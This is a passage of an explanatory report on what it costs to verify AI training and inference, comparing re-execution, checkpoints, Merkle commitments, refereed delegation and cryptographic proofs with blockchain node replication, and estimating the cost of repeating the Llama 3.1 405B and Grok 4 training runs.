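# What It Costs to Verify AI Training and Inference: Re-execution, Blockchains and Cryptographic Proofs

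## What does it take to check a computation?

Verifying a computation means establishing that a claimed result came from running a stated program on a stated input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the overlap between blockchains and AI, write this as Output = Program(Input). The simplest way to check it is to run the program again and see whether it produces the same output. That takes little computing for a payroll calculation, but the program for a large AI model may have run on thousands of specialized chips for months, and few outsiders own that much hardware.

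The AI models in this report are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples, and inference runs the finished model to produce outputs. Both often happen on somebody else's hardware, and the customer sees only the result. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list ways an operator could do less than it promised without being noticed: it could answer from a smaller or more heavily compressed model, fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on only some of the data a customer supplied, or skip a privacy step it had declared.

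In this report, the trainer is the party that ran the computation and makes a claim about it, and the auditor is the outsider who checks that claim. A company that only serves a model has the same role as the trainer. Cryptographers call the auditor the verifier. They use "prover" for whoever produces a cryptographic proof, which is usually the trainer.

### The claims an auditor may test

The broadest claim about a training run is that a declared program ran through every step with the stated code, model design and settings. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for settling disputes between hired compute providers, gives the example of a lazy provider that trains for less time than it says and returns an approximate result.

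A claim about training data is narrower. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a protocol that a trainer passes with high probability if and only if it reported the dataset that produced the weights. They consider a trainer that used forbidden data and reports a different dataset only because it expects not to be caught.

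An auditor may also want to know how much compute a run used, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor the chips that train large models, and treats this total as an indicator of what a model can do. A trainer could therefore have reason to understate it where a rule sets a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds claims that certain operations did not take place. Checking those requires a record of everything the chips did. For inference, an auditor may want to check that a given output came from a named model and not from a cheaper substitute.

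A good enough record of a training run can be used to verify its program, data and compute together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says partial re-running can check practically all properties of a run, because the operator hands the entire record to a data center that both sides trust. Lighter evidence supports narrower conclusions, as with tests that look for signs that a model has memorized particular examples. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing outsourced training, accepts such tests as evidence of data use but not that the provider followed the declared process.

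All of these claims concern work that the trainer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of whether a declaration is accurate from whether the declared work obeys the rules and whether undeclared work exists. Repeating a computation directly checks only the declaration's accuracy, so a trainer that truthfully records a forbidden run will pass this check.

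### A training run as a chain of steps

Training proceeds in steps, each using one batch of examples. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for the batch, and the program measures how wrong they are. In the backward pass, the program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then updates the weights.

Most optimizers store values from earlier steps, so the weights alone are not enough to repeat a step. The weights and these stored values together form the training state. Arun and colleagues note that with the common optimizer Adam, the stored values take up twice as much room as the weights. A model with 8 billion weights at four bytes each therefore has a training state of about 96 gigabytes, with 32 for the weights and 64 for the stored values.

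Write S₀ for the starting state and B₁, B₂, … for the batches in order. A run of n steps is then a chain:

S₀ → S₁ → S₂ → … → Sₙ, where each Sᵢ = Step(Sᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ).

The starting weights and the order of the data are random, but a random-number generator produces them, so anyone who knows its seed can regenerate them.

The trainer has to compute the chain in order, since nobody can compute S₅₀₀₀ without S₄₉₉₉. But if the trainer saves copies of the state at chosen steps, called checkpoints, an auditor can check the stretches between them in any order. For example, the auditor can load the state at step 5,000, repeat the next hundred steps with the declared batches, and compare the result with the saved state at step 5,100. Other machines can check other stretches at the same time. If every stretch is right, and each begins exactly where the last one ended, the whole chain is right.

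The auditor must also check the beginning of the chain. Shavit points out that a trainer could present its finished weights as the random starting point and claim that no training had happened. He proposes requiring that the starting weights come from a known generator and a short seed, so that the auditor can regenerate them. He calls the full record of settings, seeds, ordered data and checkpoints a training transcript.

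Inference is simpler than training. The weights stay fixed from one request to the next, and there is no backward pass. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, but this dependence ends with the answer. To repeat the computation, an auditor needs the weights, the prompt, and the seed used for any random choice of tokens. Checking inference therefore means checking many small, separate computations that use the same weights, rather than one very long computation that keeps changing them. Allen and colleagues say that training needs orders of magnitude more computation, memory and input data than inference.

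Both kinds of check rely on two honest runs agreeing. On real chips, the results may differ slightly because chips round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. Making two runs of a program give identical bits, called bitwise reproducibility, takes deliberate effort.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A trainer may not want to give an outsider 96 gigabytes of valuable state every few minutes, and an auditor may not want to store it. But the auditor needs to know that the checkpoint it inspects next month is the one the trainer saved today. A hash function provides this assurance by turning data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. NIST, the US standards institute, compares this value to a fingerprint of the file.

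According to NIST's *Hash Functions*, a secure hash function must make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, an input that produces a given hash, or a second input with the same hash as a given first one. For SHA-256, the easiest of these tasks is finding any two inputs with the same hash, which has a rated strength of 128 bits, or roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts.

A trainer can commit to a checkpoint by publishing its hash. The trainer later opens the commitment by giving the checkpoint to an auditor, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. A swapped checkpoint would give a different hash. Before the trainer opens the commitment, outsiders learn nothing useful about the contents, provided the trainer mixes in a random value wherever the contents would be easy to guess.

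The value of a commitment depends largely on when it is made. Shavit suggests that trainers commit to their settings and data batches before a run begins, when they do not yet know what weights will result and so cannot compose a false history that ends at the right ones. The commitment also prevents them from revising the records once they know what the auditor will ask for. The committed data could still be false, since a hash of invented records looks like any other hash.

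With a single hash over a million records, the auditor would need all million to check one. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing in pairs. Take four items, x1 to x4, and let H(a, b) stand for the hash of a and b written one after the other:

```
              root = H(h12, h34)
             /                  \
     h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
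       /       \            /       \
   h1=H(x1)  h2=H(x2)   h3=H(x3)  h4=H(x4)
```

The trainer publishes only the root. Suppose the auditor asks for x3. The trainer sends x3 and the hashes h4 and h12. The auditor hashes x3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and checks that the result equals the published root. x1, x2 and x4 stay private. If the trainer had altered x3, the auditor would get a different h3, and therefore a different h34 and root.

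*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the certificates that identify websites, calls such a list of hashes an inclusion proof. The proof grows by one hash each time the number of items doubles, so four items need two hashes and a million need about twenty, or 640 bytes. Arun and colleagues build a tree over every operation in a training step, so a trainer can reveal one matrix multiplication for inspection without sending the rest.

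### Four ways to check

In full re-execution, the auditor repeats the entire computation and compares results, so it doesn't have to trust anyone's word about the outcome. In sampled re-execution, the auditor repeats only some stretches between checkpoints that the trainer saved, and relies on the trainer having been unable to predict which stretches would be chosen. In refereed delegation, a client pays two or more parties to run the same task. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power narrows the dispute to one small operation and runs it, so the client need only trust that at least one of the parties is honest. With a cryptographic proof, the prover does extra computation, often a lot, to produce a short certificate that the auditor can check in milliseconds to seconds. The auditor trusts the mathematical assumptions behind the proof system.

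Trusted hardware is the alternative to checking. A chip isolates the program and signs a statement of what it ran. Allen and colleagues put the overhead below 7 percent for inference on an 8-billion-parameter model. But the auditor must trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

### What a check costs

One formula can hold all four methods. Let C be the cost of the original computation. The cost that verification adds, as a share of C, is

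**d + p·h**

Here d is the always-on overhead, the extra cost of running the computation so that it can be checked later. The trainer bears this cost even if no auditor ever checks. The sampled share p is the fraction of the computation that somebody repeats or proves. The overhead factor h is the cost of checking or proving a piece of work divided by the cost of doing it originally.

These terms fit the running costs Shavit expects of a monitoring system. Pauses to save checkpoints and the storage for them belong to d, and the compute for verifying transcripts is p·h. He expects all of these costs to grow in proportion to the trainer's total compute, so it makes sense to measure them as a share of C. He also thinks trainers would comply far more readily with a 1 percent overhead than with a 20 percent one. Fixed costs, such as building a data center that both sides trust, are additional.

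The size of d depends a good deal on how often the trainer records its state. Arun and colleagues needed around 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer values of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Apple M3 processor. Suppose that a training step also took 15 seconds and that training stopped during the hashing. A hash after every step would then give d = 1 and double the bill, while a hash after every hundredth step would give d = 0.01. (A trainer can also hash in parallel with training, which lowers the figure further.)

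A full repeat has p = 1 and h = 1. If d is negligible, the added share is 1, so the total cost of the computation doubles. Choi and colleagues conclude that a government checking every developer this way would have to spend as much on compute as all of them combined. If the auditor instead repeats 3 percent of the steps, and saving checkpoints adds 1 percent, the added share is 0.01 + 0.03 × 1, or 4 percent.

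Refereed delegation adds to both terms. The method needs bitwise reproducibility, and the software that Arun and colleagues wrote to achieve it slowed a 1-billion-parameter model by around 60 percent, so d = 0.6 for the original run. A second provider repeats the whole run at the same slower pace, so p = 1 and h = 1.6. Verification therefore adds about 2.2 times C, before any dispute.

Proofs require a lot of computation mainly because h is large. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step on a data-center chip takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At h = 1,000, proving every step adds 1,000C, and a trainer willing to add 10 percent to C could prove one step in ten thousand. A small p can offset a large h, but the auditor then checks far fewer steps than re-execution would with the same computation. Proving one step in every thousand takes as much computation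 as repeating all thousand once.

The formula also covers a group in which every computer checks all the work, as public blockchains are designed to do. If N computers each do the same work, one does the original and each of the others repeats it in full, so p = 1, h = 1 and the added share is N − 1. Ten computers add nine times the original computation, and a thousand add 999 times.

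## Why do blockchain nodes repeat every computation?

The designers of public blockchains deliberately accepted this N − 1. In a blockchain, many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of the same record of transactions. New transactions go into blocks, which the nodes add to the end of the chain one at a time. On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, most transactions are payments. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also runs smart contracts, which are programs on the chain that anyone can call by sending a transaction. Both networks are permissionless, meaning that anyone can start a node without giving a name and leave at will.

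### Why a node cannot take another node's word

When a new block arrives in which Alice's account holds 50 coins, a node works out her balance from the transactions so that it doesn't have to rely on other nodes. If it accepted the majority's answer, one person could run ten thousand nodes and outvote everybody else. This is known as a Sybil attack, and Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, treat it as a special threat because the participants are anonymous. Relying on a few reputable nodes instead would bring back the trusted party that a blockchain is supposed to do without.

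An Ethereum full node holds the current state, which consists of every account's balance and every contract's stored data. When a block arrives, the node runs its transactions in order and updates the state. The block also contains the root of a Merkle tree over the state its producer computed. The node computes the root of its own result and rejects the block if the two differ. A training run has the same form, Sᵢ = Step(Sᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ), with batches of data in place of blocks of transactions. Results are easier to compare on Ethereum than in training because its programs use whole-number arithmetic, so honest nodes get identical bits on any hardware.

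Validators are the nodes that vote on new blocks, and each has put down a deposit that it can lose for misbehaving. In *Delayed Execution and Free DA*, Toni and Francesco explain that a validator must execute every transaction in a block before voting for it. If any sender cannot pay for the computation their transaction uses, the whole block is invalid.

Sampling would therefore be a poor substitute for running every transaction. A node that ran a random 3 percent of the transactions would miss a single forged payment 97 percent of the time, and one forged payment can create any amount of money. Later transactions that spent this money would look valid to anyone who had accepted the forgery.

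### What the redundancy buys

The best-known defense of this repetition is Nick Szabo's *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*. Szabo, who proposed smart contracts in the 1990s, concedes that Bitcoin uses a great deal of electricity, sends far more messages than it needs to, and handles fewer transactions per second than PayPal or Visa. He argues that in exchange for this poor computational scalability, Bitcoin gains "social scalability", an institution's ability to include more people, and more varied people, despite the limits of human minds.

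Szabo's argument starts from the rough estimate that a person can keep up relationships with about 150 others. Dealing with more people than that means dealing with strangers, and worrying about what each might do takes effort that people don't have to spare. Markets, contract law and accounting controls help by reducing the harm that strangers can do, which Szabo calls trust minimization.

Blockchain nodes repeat every computation so that users don't have to trust whoever runs any one machine. The administrator of a bank's server can change its records in secret, so customers must trust the bank's staff and the auditors and courts that oversee them. Those courts belong to one country, which makes the bank less useful to people elsewhere. When every node recomputes the ledger, a secret change on one machine has no effect on the others, so people who share no language or legal system can use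 the same money.

Szabo says that no technology is fully trustless, and that a group controlling well under 100 percent of a network's computing power or deposits can still do damage. The protection also covers only people who run a node, a limit he doesn't dwell on. Someone whose phone wallet gets a balance from a company's node is trusting that company, much as a customer trusts a bank.

This makes the cost of running a node central to his case, because if only large firms can afford one, everyone else has to trust them. His argument also supports any other method that protects participants by letting each of them check the ledger cheaply, but when Bitcoin began in 2009, repeating the work was the only practical way to do that.

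### How the modest node sets the limit

Let W be the work in one block and T the time between blocks. Let r be the speed at which a modest node executes transactions, and f the share of the interval that it can spend on execution, since it also needs time to download the block and pass it on. The node keeps up only if

**W ≤ f·r·T**

The network's capacity, meaning the work it completes per second, is W/T, which cannot exceed f·r. This limit does not depend on the number of nodes, N, because each new node uses all its computing power to repeat the others' work. The total work per block is N·W, but a network of 10,000 nodes still has the capacity of one modest machine. Teutsch and Reitwießner compare the capacity of both Bitcoin and Ethereum to that of a typical smartphone.

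Ethereum measures W in gas. Each operation is assigned an amount of gas that roughly reflects the work it causes, and a plain payment uses 21,000. With a limit of 60 million gas per block and one block every 12 seconds, the network processes at most 5 million gas per second. That is enough for about 2,860 plain payments per block, or 238 per second, and fewer if people use complicated contracts.

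The node must execute more than 5 million gas per second because f is well below 1. Validators are due to vote four seconds after the start of each interval. If a block takes two seconds to arrive, the node has two seconds left to execute it and must run at 30 million gas per second to vote on time. If download times stayed the same, a limit of 600 million gas would require 300 million per second.

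Validators set the gas limit themselves. Each block's producer can raise or lower it by about a thousandth, so validators could double it in under three hours if they all pushed it upward. They have moved far more slowly because a higher limit makes it harder for slower machines to keep up. According to *EIP-8025* (von Daniels, 2026), a post from Ethereum's proof researchers, the work of checking a block grows in proportion to its gas, so a higher limit makes a node harder to run. A node must also store the whole state, which grows as people use the chain.

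A safe limit depends on the slowest block an attacker could construct, since they can fill it with whichever operations take longest to process for their price. Ethereum suffered such denial-of-service attacks in 2016, and its developers responded by raising the gas prices of the operations involved.

### Proof of work does not check the transactions

Bitcoin's nodes have to repeat computations even though its best-known computation, a puzzle called proof of work, is hard to do and easy to check. Miners, the nodes that compete to add the next block, combine the block's contents with a number of their choice and hash the result. They keep changing the number until the hash falls below a target. They have to guess because nobody can predict a hash. If the hash must begin with 40 zero bits, a miner needs about 2⁴⁰ attempts on average, or roughly a trillion. Another node can check the winning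 number by hashing once.

A correct solution shows that somebody did a lot of computation for this particular block. Szabo describes the puzzle as deliberately demanding and says its only output is proof of the work done. That work determines who adds the next block, and it makes old blocks hard to replace, because an attacker would have to solve those blocks' puzzles again.

But solving the puzzle doesn't show that the block's transactions are valid. Suppose a miner writes a block that awards him a thousand coins he isn't entitled to, and then solves the puzzle for it. The other nodes hash the block once to confirm the solution, then run the transactions, find the false award and reject the block. Confirming the solution takes almost no computation, however hard the puzzle was, but running the transactions takes each node about as much computation as it took the miner.

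This explains why, in Teutsch and Reitwießner's account, the miners were perhaps the most powerful computing resource in history but processed transactions only about as fast as a phone. Bitcoin's mining hardware probably drew over 500 megawatts when Szabo wrote, and nearly all of that power went into guessing puzzle solutions. Adding miners doesn't speed up the chain either, because the nodes make the puzzle harder when solutions come too quickly.

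Ethereum has since shown that re-execution does not depend on proof of work. In September 2022 it replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which validators who have put down deposits take turns producing blocks. Its electricity use fell by more than 99 percent, while its nodes continued to re-execute every transaction.

### The verifier's dilemma

In 2015, Luu, Teutsch and co-authors described a second limit, which comes from incentives rather than hardware, and named it the verifier's dilemma. Miners are paid for adding blocks but not for checking other miners' blocks. While a miner checks the latest block, rivals are already guessing at the next one. But a miner who skips the check may build on an invalid block, and then honest nodes will reject both blocks.

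If checking a block takes v seconds and a new block arrives every T seconds, a miner who waits for the check before starting on the next puzzle loses a share v/T of its mining time. A miner who never checks wastes its work whenever the previous block was invalid, which happens for some share q of blocks. Skipping the check therefore wastes less mining time, roughly, if q is smaller than v/T. If a check takes a quarter of a second and a block arrives every 12.5 seconds, v/T is 2 percent. Blocks ten times as large would raise it to 20 percent.

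While most miners check blocks, invalid ones are rare, because a miner who produces one has paid to solve the puzzle and gets no reward. This is also when each miner has the most to gain by skipping the checks. If enough miners skip them, invalid blocks survive longer and the deterrent weakens. Teutsch and Reitwießner conclude that a network cannot take on more transactions, or more complex ones, without risking invalid ones on the chain. They regard this risk as a more fundamental limit than the repeated work.

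On 4 July 2015, just after Bitcoin's stricter rule about signatures came into force, a miner with outdated software produced a block that broke the new rule. According to the warning posted on bitcoin.org at the time, roughly half of the network's mining power was working without fully checking blocks. Those miners built on the invalid block, and their chain reached six blocks before the valid one overtook it. The miners involved lost their rewards.

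Nodes running up-to-date software rejected the bad blocks throughout, so Teutsch and Reitwießner overstate a little when they write that the episode temporarily derailed the entire network. The people at risk were those with old software or lightweight wallets, who relied on miners to have checked the blocks. This supports Szabo's case for letting every user verify. The episode also shows that people will skip even quick checks, since the miners were saving only seconds and Bitcoin's blocks are ten minutes apart.

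Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, studied the problem in Ethereum when it still used proof of work. They measured the running times of more than 300,000 smart contracts and used them to simulate mining. They found that not checking was often more profitable than checking. Two remedies worked in the simulations. Running the checks in parallel reduces v, and deliberately inserting invalid blocks increases q.

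Teutsch and Reitwießner had arrived at something like the second remedy while designing TrueBit, a market in which an Ethereum user could pay a stranger to run a large computation and other strangers to check it. A fee for each check, however large, gives checkers no reason to look carefully. A bounty for each error found rewards careful work, but nobody will look for errors they don't expect to exist.

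TrueBit therefore makes the worker occasionally submit a wrong answer, at random, and pays a large prize to whoever catches it. The designers call these prizes the system's "Achilles' heel" because people will look for ways to win them without checking the work. For instance, a worker might tell a friend that its answer is deliberately wrong.

### Moving the work off the chain

TrueBit was also an early attempt to avoid having every node repeat the work. It is a form of refereed delegation, with Ethereum's nodes as the referee. Optimistic rollups apply this idea to whole blockchains. A rollup is a second chain whose operator executes transactions away from Ethereum, then posts to Ethereum the transaction data and a commitment to the resulting state. In an optimistic rollup, Ethereum's nodes accept the result unless somebody challenges it within a set period, usually about a week. If somebody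 does, the nodes again serve as the referee.

If ten watchers each repeat a rollup's transactions, they add ten times the original computation, however many nodes Ethereum has. The rollup can also process more transactions than a node on modest hardware could, since only the operator and the watchers have to keep up. But users must wait before they can withdraw money to Ethereum, and they depend on at least one competent watcher being online and checking the transactions.

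Teutsch and Reitwießner doubt that anyone in a large public system will keep checking results without being paid, so they built in payments. They also note that a challenge has no effect unless it reaches the chain, so a false result would stand if miners kept challenges out of their blocks.

A rollup's operator can avoid the waiting period by attaching a validity proof, a succinct proof that the new state follows from the transactions. Ethereum's nodes check the proof, so watchers don't need to repeat the computation. Von Daniels says such systems have run on rollups for years.

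Unlike re-execution, which every node repeats, a proof has to be generated only once for the whole network. If checking a proof takes computation c and there are N nodes, the added share is h + N·c/C, compared with N − 1 for replication. With 10,000 nodes, an overhead factor of 1,000, and a check that takes a hundredth of the original computation, proving adds 1,000 times the original computation and checking adds 100 times. The total is 1,100, compared with 9,999 if every node repeats the work. An overhead that would be impractical for one person checking one result can therefore save computation when thousands of people need to check the same result.

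### Ethereum's plan to check proofs

Even with rollups, every full node still repeats Ethereum's own transactions. The next step would be to prove those too. *EIP-8025* (Wedderburn, Drake and colleagues, 2025) is the design furthest along. It is a draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal that specifies "optional execution proofs". It relies on zkVMs, virtual machines that can produce a cryptographic proof that they ran a program correctly. A zkVM set up to run Ethereum's transactions is often called a zkEVM.

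Under the draft, the prover gathers the parts of the state that a block's transactions use, along with the hashes that tie them to the known state root. It then runs the block inside the zkVM and sends the resulting proof to the rest of the network. Another node can check that proof without holding Ethereum's state, and the time this takes does not depend on how much gas the block used. Von Daniels gives the example of a 60-million-gas block and a 600-million-gas block, which take about the same time to verify. For a node that relies on proofs, the limit described above no longer depends on r. The gas limit could then rise while people with modest machines stayed on the network, as Szabo's argument requires.

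Each proof may be at most 400 KiB, and the network would carry up to four kinds of proof per block, each from a different proof system. Wedderburn and colleagues have not yet set the minimum number of proofs a node would have to verify before treating a block as proven. Requiring more than one would give some protection against a flaw in a single proof system.

The main obstacle used to be speed, since a proof is of little use to validators if it arrives after they have to vote. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of Ethereum's development, reported that proving time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and that costs had fallen 45-fold. On the hardware the foundation had chosen as its target, zkVMs could prove 99 percent of Ethereum's blocks in under 10 seconds, which fits within the 12-second interval. (These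 blocks involve far less arithmetic than a large AI model, so the speeds do not carry over to AI.)

Proving has since become faster. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes an October 2026 trial on Sepolia, one of Ethereum's test networks. The trial used 16 RTX 5090 graphics cards, eight for each of two versions of the node software, and had produced more than 36,000 proofs. Most people don't have eight high-end cards at home, but a network needs only a few provers. Provers can fail to deliver proofs, but they cannot get a false block accepted as long as the proof system is sound.

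Validators need more than a fast average, because the slowest blocks must also be proved in time. Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so the 1 percent that missed Kadianakis's 10-second mark would be 72 blocks a day. Von Daniels warns that an attacker could also craft a block that takes minutes to prove.

Security is the larger worry. Nodes that re-execute a block can expose a bug in another node's software, but if they all rely on the same faulty proof system, none of them will notice the error. Kadianakis points out that an attacker who can forge a proof can create money from nothing. Researchers had also disproved some of the mathematical conjectures behind the systems' security estimates. Kadianakis set a target of 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026, with proofs no larger than 300 KiB. These goals conflict because more security usually means larger proofs.

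For these reasons the draft keeps re-execution. Provers would be unpaid volunteers, and nodes that check proofs would still execute every block themselves, using the proofs as an additional check. Dropping re-execution would require another proposal and a later upgrade.

### Where the plan stands in December 2026

Even this cautious version has been delayed. Ethereum changes its rules through upgrades called forks, which node operators must install to stay on the network. The next fork, Glamsterdam, was due in the first half of 2026. Developers now tentatively plan to activate it on 26 January 2027 if a test deployment on 15 December goes well, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Unchained.

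Glamsterdam should make proofs easier to use, though it does not introduce them. Nodes will have until the following block to finish validating a block's execution, which gives provers more time. Each block will also come with a list of the parts of the state it touches, so provers can fetch the data early and work in parallel.

Von Daniels proposed optional proofs (EIP-8025) in May 2026 for the fork after that, Hegotá. In September, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) ranked 62 proposals for Hegotá and placed EIP-8025 in the tier expected to ship. One group in the upgrade's discussion thread, *EIP-8081*, supported the proposal but wanted the option to defer it by one fork if it would delay Hegotá.

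By mid-November, *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), the official list of what the fork will contain, showed EIP-8025 as "Declined for Inclusion", with no stated reason. Basis Desk reports that in early December developers also agreed to drop a feature against transaction censorship, which had been planned as one of Hegotá's two main changes. The fork will now focus on signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Developers are choosing between a launch in March or April 2027 and one in June or July.

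Validators on Ethereum's main network therefore still re-execute every transaction. If the Hegotá list doesn't change, they will continue to do so after both upgrades, and even optional proofs will not arrive until a later fork. For now, the engineer running the Sepolia trial advises validators to keep executing blocks and not to base their votes on proofs.

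## What would it cost to repeat a whole training run?

Ethereum's validators can re-execute every block because a modest computer processes one in a second or two. A large training run takes months on far more powerful hardware, and enough figures are public to estimate what repeating one would cost.

### Llama 3.1 405B, a documented case

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, in 2024. It is small by the standards of late 2026, but Meta disclosed far more about its training than leading developers do now. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the run at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and cite cost estimates of $60 million to $120 million. (Another published estimate is $170 million.)

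The length of a repeat depends on how fast the chips work in practice. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision Meta used, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Lockwood, in *Llama 3.1*, reproduces figures from a talk on Meta's infrastructure by Pavan Balaji, who gave 380 to 400 trillion operations a second for each of the 16,384 chips. At the higher speed, the sum is:

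3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

At the lower speed, the run takes 71 days. At either speed, it takes at least 26 million chip-hours, or about 3,000 years on a single H100.

An auditor with the same hardware would therefore need about ten weeks. With a tenth of the chips, the repeat would take nearly two years, and with a hundredth, or 164 chips, it would take 18 to 19 years. The bill would hardly change, because renting one chip for ten hours costs about as much as renting ten chips for one hour. It might fall a little, because each chip may work faster in a smaller cluster. Balaji's figure for a cluster half the size was 430 trillion operations a second per chip. But a smaller cluster divides up the additions differently, so matching the trainer's results exactly takes extra care.

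Checkpoints also let an auditor repeat the run faster. Nine evenly spaced checkpoints would divide it into ten stretches, which ten clusters of 16,384 chips could repeat in parallel in about a week, using the same total number of chip-hours. At the 12 bytes per weight used earlier, each checkpoint would take up about 4.9 terabytes, which is little storage for a company of Meta's size.

Verification adds the always-on overhead d to the cost of the repeat itself. This overhead comes mainly from making the run reproducible, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report slowed a 7-billion-weight Llama model by 1.6 to 8.2 percent on eight H100s. If the larger model slowed by the same percentage in both the original run and the repeat, verification would add between 1.03 and 1.16 times the original cost, or $103 million to $116 million for a $100 million run.

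That may be optimistic. Balaji's figures come from setups that split each layer's calculations among eight chips, a technique called tensor parallelism. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call tensor parallelism the hard case, because the settings that currently make it reproducible reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent. They propose new software to avoid the loss.

### The largest runs since then

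Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest training run with a known size. xAI released the model in 2025, and its training took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 13 times as many as Llama's. In a study of the resources used for Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It notes significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague.

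Repeating the run would take about 102 days on 100,000 H100s, 2.8 years on 10,000 and 28 years on 1,000. The cluster that trained Llama would need about 20 months. Epoch AI estimates that the original run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A repeat using the same amount would consume as much as 31 average wind turbines produce in a year.

Compute estimates for newer models are little more than guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, found no reliable figures for recent models. It quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that training Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations, which roughly matches the long-term trend. At Grok 4's cost per operation, repeating a run of that size would cost about $1 billion.

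A formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a second estimate. It divides the number of operations by the speed a chip actually achieves to get chip-hours, then multiplies by the hourly price. At Llama's 400 trillion operations per second and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁷ operations cost about $1.4 billion. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, so the true cost could be lower. These estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's 2024 forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

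A leading developer could afford to repeat a run like this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 billion is about nine days of that spending. A public auditor responsible for the whole industry would find the cost much harder to meet. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. Repeating each one once would cost about $3 billion at Grok 4's rate, even if they all only just passed that mark.

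### What an auditor needs besides money

A hundred thousand H100s are hard to find, even for an auditor who can pay for them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI chips have the computing power of 17.1 million H100s, so the auditor would need about 0.6 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of all AI compute at the end of 2025. Several of them also build leading models.

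Buying a cluster would be slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data center in Memphis with the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. At that rate, a site equal to 100,000 H100s would cost an auditor about $3.2 billion upfront. Renting is more realistic. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

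The auditor might then be renting chips from a competitor of the company under audit. Developers already accept something similar. A stock-market filing by SpaceX, quoted in Willison (2026), shows that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use data centers where SpaceX also trains Grok. So the need to protect secrets doesn't necessarily stop a company from training on a rival's machines. But either side can end that contract with 90 days' notice, so an auditor on the same terms could lose its chips before finishing a 102-day repeat.

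The auditor also needs everything that went into the run. Meta published Llama's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't repeat the training. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code and only four had open-source code, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models.

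An exact repeat requires more than the data and code. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the trainer also save the training state, the random seeds, the position in the dataset, the numerical precision and the order in which the chips combined their results. Much of this is a trade secret, and the complete record would give the auditor most of what it takes to copy the model. Shavit therefore wants the trainer and auditor to run the check together on securely held records, so that the trainer doesn't have to disclose its data or weights.

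Repeating the run also takes time. An auditor who starts when training ends and has a cluster the same size as the trainer's would finish ten weeks later for Llama and more than three months later for Grok 4. The company may have released the model by then. Shavit notes that once weights exist, people can copy them undetectably, so a late finding can support a penalty, but the model can't be recalled.

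An auditor that repeated the run one checkpoint behind the trainer would finish soon after it, but would have to reserve a second cluster of the same size for the whole run. Training compute for frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an audit center that could repeat this year's largest run in three months would need 15 months to repeat next year's.

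### Reinforcement learning and abandoned runs

The figures so far apply best to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

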